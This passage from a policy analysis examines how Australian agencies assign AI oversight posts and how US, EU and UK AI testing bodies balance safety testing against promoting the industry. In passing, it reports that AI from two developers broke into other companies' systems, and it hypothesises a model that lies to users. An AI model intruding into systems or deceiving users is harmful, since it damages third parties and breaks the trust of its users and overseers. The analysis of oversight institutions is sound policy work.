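Officials' titles don't always show who can approve AI use, though. In an AI statement last updated in April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government, names its chief operating officer and chief information officer as its accountable officials. But its chief AI officer, whose post exists to promote AI, can approve low- and medium-risk uses after an impact assessment. Only high-risk uses go to the executive committee, and the Ombudsman currently has none, so in practice the chief AI officer can approve every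 tool.

Nobody seems to have published a count of agencies where one person holds both posts. The Department of Finance counted appointments in its Senate briefing, and GovAI lists agencies without naming their officers. One person is known to hold both posts at each of three agencies, the federal police, ASIC and IP Australia, but the total can't be estimated from these because more than half of the agencies that iTnews contacted disclosed no plans. The government could probably produce a count by comparing two lists, since agencies must tell the DTA who their accountable officials are and tell Finance who their chief AI officers are. An outsider could start with ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, which tracks the published AI statements of 112 agencies. But many of those statements give job titles without names, and one person can hold two titles.

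### One deputy head at IP Australia

IP Australia, which grants patents and registers trade marks, made its deputy director general the accountable official in November 2024 and chief AI officer in February 2026. It argued that appointing two people would "set up a dichotomy" between driving adoption and answering for risk, and that this would not fit its risk framework or "positive risk culture".

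This argument has some merit. If one executive is in charge of risk, colleagues who promote AI may come to see risk as that executive's problem. But in its guidance, Finance already expects chief AI officers to respect risk limits, so appointing two people need not have that effect. The argument would also justify a shared post in an agency of any size, whereas Finance mentioned smaller agencies as the likely exception, and IP Australia has about 1,100 staff.

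In June 2026 the Australian National Audit Office judged IP Australia's use of AI in handling patents "largely effective", but its monitoring of the results only "partly effective". Of the agency's 30 AI tools in use, 13 had completed and endorsed risk assessments, five had drafts, and 12 had no documented assessment. An internal panel had started reviewing the older tools, which it expected to take six to 12 months, but the agency paused that work. The agency had also not begun the regular follow-up reviews its own policy required. None of the four patent tools had an up-to-date security assessment.

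The audit office does not attribute these gaps to one official holding both posts, and the dates make that an unlikely cause of most of them. IP Australia introduced the four patent tools between 2018 and 2021, before the government had an AI policy and before either post existed. The agency began requiring AI risk assessments only in December 2024. When the audit came out, the deputy had held both posts for about four months.

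The pause is the only gap that might be related to the shared post. IP Australia told the auditors about it in April 2026, two months after the deputy became chief AI officer. The agency said it was waiting for an internal review of its AI governance to finish. It had hired an outside reviewer of AI governance in December 2025, before the second appointment. The audit does not identify who ordered the pause or suggest that adoption targets played a part.

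IP Australia also managed adoption poorly. In 2019 its board asked for a plan to track the time saved and quality gained from AI, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone started one. Staff later drafted estimates of the benefits of three patent tools but never finished them. Between September 2023 and January 2026 the agency went through seven reviews of its AI and automation governance without systematically tracking their recommendations. These lapses look more like a general failure to follow up than a sacrifice of safety for adoption. Combining the two duties in one post may still have contributed, because an official under pressure to show adoption could also neglect benefits, which are harder to measure than the number of tools in use.

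The best evidence of a working check is the review of a chatbot that answers the public's questions about infringement of patents and other rights. In June 2025 the team developing it rated several of its risks as low, including the risk to privacy and the risk of leading someone into a bad business decision. The internal panel, whose members cover security, data, law and risk, refused to endorse those ratings. The dispute went to a panel of senior executives, who made the agency's head responsible for the chatbot's risks and required a privacy assessment and a governance plan. The agency also took legal advice, changed its approach, and released the chatbot for public testing in April 2026.

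So staff below the deputy could hold up a project, and in this case a dispute went above the deputy to the agency head. An expert panel that rejects an optimistic rating may protect the public more than a second senior title would. But the panel rejected the ratings eight months before the deputy took on the adoption post, so the episode does not show how one person with both posts would handle such a dispute. The senior panel could not refuse the project either. Its job was to make sure the team had described the risks properly and had suitable oversight.

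### The tax office had gaps before it had either post

The Australian Taxation Office could be compared with IP Australia, because the Australian National Audit Office examined its AI in an earlier audit, published in 2025. The auditors called the tax office's arrangements "partly effective". In August 2024, 32 of the 43 AI models the tax office had built and was using (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment.

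The gaps in the tax office's AI assessments are not evidence for or against having two people, because auditors found them before the office had either official. At the time of the count, the tax office had finished ethics assessments for 26% of its models. IP Australia, where one person holds both posts, had finished risk assessments for 43% of its tools. The tax office named an accountable official in November 2024, three months after the auditors' count, and the government created the chief AI officer post a year after that.

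The two agencies were also counting different things. Since January 2022 the tax office had required ethics assessments only for new or significantly changed work, so some of its older models did not need one. Ten of the 22 models it had introduced since then (45%) had been through an assessment, which is close to IP Australia's figure. The tax office's models also do more sensitive work than IP Australia's patent tools, and seven of them automatically select cases for compliance action.

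The tax office had already combined similar duties without using either title. One deputy commissioner was responsible for both the risk that the office would get too little value from data and analytics and the risk that it would misuse them. The office rated both risks above the level it was willing to accept and planned to reduce both through the same data strategy, which included its plans for more AI. In November 2024 the same deputy commissioner became the accountable official. A researcher who sorted agencies by official title would have missed this combination.

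### What a fair comparison would measure

A comparison of agencies where one official holds both roles with agencies that split them between two would first have to record who can actually approve, delay or refuse a tool. The Ombudsman's chief AI officer can approve most uses, while the foreign ministry's chief AI officer works for the accountable official. Counting both agencies simply as examples of separation would make it harder to see any real difference between having one official and having two.

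The agencies would also need to be similar in size, budget, staff and the kinds of AI they use. Small agencies are more likely to give both posts to one person and may also have fewer specialists to test tools, so in a simple comparison the effects of short staffing could look like effects of combining the posts. Following the same agencies over time would help. Suppose agencies with two holders go from assessing 70% of their tools before use to 80%, while agencies with one holder go from 40% to 60%. The first group still assesses a larger share, but the second has improved by twice as many percentage points. Neither the final share nor the improvement would be enough on its own to show which arrangement works better.

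Researchers would need to check the quality of assessments as well as count them, because an official in a hurry can approve a poor one. Outside experts could rate the risks of a sample of tools again without knowing whether the same person held both posts at each agency. If sharing the posts weakens caution, agencies with one official in both should have rated a tool as less risky than the experts did more often than agencies with two officials. The researchers would also want to count how often a reviewer delayed or changed a tool and, as in a comparison of US agencies, how many faults were found before and after release.

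The comparison should also count the drawbacks of caution, such as the time from proposal to use and the useful tools that agencies dropped. Finance's fear that one official with both roles would stifle innovation can be tested as readily as the fear that such an official would neglect safety.

Some of the data should soon exist, because by 15 December 2026 agencies must have a register of the AI uses that the policy covers, including their risk ratings. They must share it with the DTA every six months. The registers will probably show differences in ratings long before differences in harm, because serious failures may be too rare to compare for years, even across more than 100 agencies.

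## Government AI testing centres that also promote the industry

Chief AI officers and accountable officials oversee the AI that their own agencies use. Some governments have also set up centres to test the most advanced AI models that companies release to the public. The American, European and British centres each belong to a department that wants the AI industry to grow. The biggest difference between them is that the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model after a bad test result, whereas the American and British testers can only report their findings.

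### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute began with $10 million and signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting.

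The US AI Safety Institute's job was safety, but it was part of NIST, whose mission already included promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed that job when he turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

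By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered the executive branch to use, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The description of the centre's role as industry's main contact stayed almost the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

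NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which fall into two groups.

| Helping the industry | Testing models |
|---|---|
| Act as companies' main contact in the government | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Help companies develop voluntary standards | Assess American and rival countries' models, and how widely people adopt foreign ones |
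| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models |
| Help to ensure US dominance of international standards | Develop test methods with other agencies |

Some of these duties help each other. Companies may show more of their work to a centre that also helps them with standards. The duty to oppose foreign regulation is harder to combine with testing. If the centre publicly reported a serious flaw in an American model, it would give foreign governments a reason for the rules the centre is supposed to oppose.

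The centre does not have a full safety duty, because it cannot delay or refuse a model. It comes closest in government purchasing, where it has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for a federal AI service. A bad result there might lose a company some sales, but the centre would not decide what to buy. Elsewhere, it can put pressure on a company mainly by publishing its findings.

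### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt does not seem to cover everything the centre publishes. The centre's website has since announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after the halt was reported. The centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. NIST's announcements include a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027.

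A centre with a duty to promote American AI has a reason to publish its findings on Chinese models and withhold those on American ones, which could lead readers to think the Chinese models are less safe than the American ones. Suppose it tested ten models from each country and found a serious flaw in three from each. If it published only the Chinese results, readers would hear about three dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones, although the two groups were equally safe.

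There is also an innocent explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so an official assessment reveals little that others couldn't find out themselves, whereas a detailed report on the hacking abilities of an unreleased American model might help criminals or foreign spies. One assessment of a Chinese model is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Closer to the White House

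The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported a more formal change, citing the news site The Information. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need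 to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

The centre also had no permanent head. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been acting director, running the centre alongside a much larger organisation.

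Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press they feared officials might change or play down the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. In August, members of Congress had started asking why the centre no longer published its reports on models.

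### Political control and the promotion duty

The timing suggests that the promotion duty alone did not cause the halt. The centre had been industry's main contact since June 2025, and ten months later it was still evaluating models and announcing results, including those for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its duties had not changed when it was reportedly told to stop. But the administration's priorities had shifted, and about a week earlier Trump had signed an order that put security agencies in charge of classified AI tests.

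The sacking and the new reporting line also look like political control. A president could do the same to a centre with no promotion duty. Trump, for example, dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had separated from nuclear promotion half a century earlier.

Lack of money is an older problem. The centre gets $10 million a year, the same amount the safety institute started with in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

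The promotion duty could still affect which findings are published under the new arrangement. Kratsios's office helps lead a policy of speeding up American AI, and Cairncross is responsible for defending computer systems. A finding could therefore stay secret because it would embarrass an American company or because it would help a hacker. Officials worried about hackers would hold back details of cyberattacks but could publish a finding that a model often lies to its users, while officials protecting the industry might hold back both. To help tell these motives apart, Congress could ask for a confidential list of every evaluation the centre has finished, with the reason for withholding any it withheld.

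Moving the centre back under Commerce would not remove the conflict. The department's job includes advancing AI trade and promoting exports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

### Who tests what under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with AI's use in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, and gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST.

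| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Design classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The head of the NSA, after consulting officials from CISA, the White House and the defence department |
| Agree on early access with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes | A clearinghouse that the Treasury sets up |
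| Run unclassified tests, including tests for biological and chemical risks | CAISSI, under its own voluntary agreements |

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Both steps are voluntary, and this part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence. The head of the NSA can decide that a model is dangerous enough to be covered, but the order gives him no power to hold back its release.

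The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. Agencies also have to do the work with existing funds.

Giving the classified tests to the NSA moves them away from the department that promotes AI exports. But the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep quiet about a weakness it can use. This conflict between two security jobs would exist even if the government had no interest in helping AI companies.

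Outsiders can't easily check how the tests work. The administration finished the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what measures the administration would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later refused to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

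By early July, the government had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the administration can force a company to do this even though its testing framework is voluntary. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it would treat another company's model the same way.

In September, six large companies also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but as of November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

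### Proposals in Congress

Bills before Congress would make some testing compulsory but assign it to very different bodies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department's laboratories have experts in nuclear and biological weapons, which is a good reason to choose them. But the department also promotes AI for scientific research and has offered its land for data centres, so it would have both promotion and safety duties, much as it does for the pilot reactors.

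The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before companies use certain algorithms in decisions about matters like jobs, housing and credit. Independent auditors would do much of the checking, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, would enforce the law along with the states. The FTC has no duty to promote AI, so this bill would separate promotion from safety more fully. But it is aimed at discrimination and other harms to individuals, and would do little about a model that helps people make weapons.

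A third proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. If the final version assigned that testing to CAISSI without changing its other duties, Congress would write the current combination of testing and industry promotion into law.

### A regulator modelled on FINRA

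Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been involved in developing.

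Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

The voluntary stage could be the most difficult. If five companies each paid a fifth of the body's budget and could leave at any time, a harsh report on one of them might cost the body 20% of its income. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but the companies would still be funding the body that examines them.

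The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three AI policy experts, compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. FINRA tries to limit the problem by requiring more public than industry members on its board. The experts warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

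They recommend separating three jobs from the beginning: writing the safety specifications, building the testing equipment and evaluating the models. AI companies could pay for the shared equipment, but none of their money should go towards deciding what counts as safe. This seems sensible, because a company gains much more from influencing the safety standard than from improving the equipment. The testing body would also need guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time. It would need good experts too, but most of them work in the industry, just as the inspectors the aviation regulator relied on worked for Boeing.

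FINRA's history shows the risk of combining duties. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to act properly while dealers kept their profit margins artificially wide. The association moved its policing into a separate subsidiary that year and later sold Nasdaq. An AI body that helped its members win customers abroad, or lobbied against foreign rules for them, could develop the same problem.

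### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 within the department responsible for digital policy. The office helps European start-ups and researchers and supports the use of AI in industry. It also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Different units handle innovation, compliance and safety, but they share a director.

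The office therefore combines promotion with enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies do not need permission from the EU AI Office to release a model. If a model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, they must notify the European Commission and assess and limit the model's risks. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, so warnings do not have to come from staff whose colleagues support the industry.

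The Commission has a strong interest in not driving AI companies away. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly to ease the burden on businesses. The proposal would also have given the AI Office more power over some systems built on general-purpose models. Political pressure could plausibly explain the proposed delay, since European companies and the US government had criticised the Act. The office's powers over general-purpose models are too new to show whether its work for start-ups makes it more lenient. Most leading models are American, so strict enforcement might even help some of the European companies the office supports.

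### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment and spreading the use of AI through the economy.

On the day the institute was renamed, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. In July 2025 it signed another with OpenAI, covering possible investment in British data centres and closer work with the institute. The department was seeking partnerships with both companies while its institute tested their models. Neither agreement is evidence that anyone softened a test, but a minister might hesitate to publicise a bad result just before a company decides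 where to invest.

The institute is partly protected from the department's work promoting the industry, because its own staff study risk while other teams pursue investment. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It relies on companies for early access to test their models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them even without a duty to promote the industry. It has still published a good deal of research on weaknesses in leading models.

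The institute's budget is also evidence that a growth ministry will not always underfund its safety testers. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does on CAISI, though other American agencies, such as the NSA, also test models.

### Who decides and who pays

| Body or proposal | Who can delay or stop a model | Who appoints them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
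| CAISSI | Nobody at the centre | The administration chooses the centre's head | Taxpayers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody under the order; the head of the NSA only decides which models are covered | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers, from existing budgets |
| Energy Department bill | The energy secretary, if a developer does not take part | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers |
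| Civil rights bill | The FTC can take a company to court | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers for enforcement, companies for audits |
| FINRA-style body | Nobody at first; later the body, if taking part becomes compulsory | Still undecided; FINRA's board has a majority of public members | AI companies, in most versions |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | EU governments nominate commissioners and the European Parliament approves them | The EU budget |
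| AI Security Institute | Nobody at the institute | The department chooses its leaders | Taxpayers |

Companies would pay the testers under most versions of the FINRA-style plan, and they would pay the auditors under the civil rights bill. A mandatory fee for all developers, at a rate set by Congress, would be a safer way to fund a FINRA-style body than voluntary contributions, because no company could cut the budget after a bad result. Congress could also give the head of a public testing centre a fixed term and a legal right to publish. Britain's Food Standards Agency got a legal right to publish in 1999, but no American AI tester has one.
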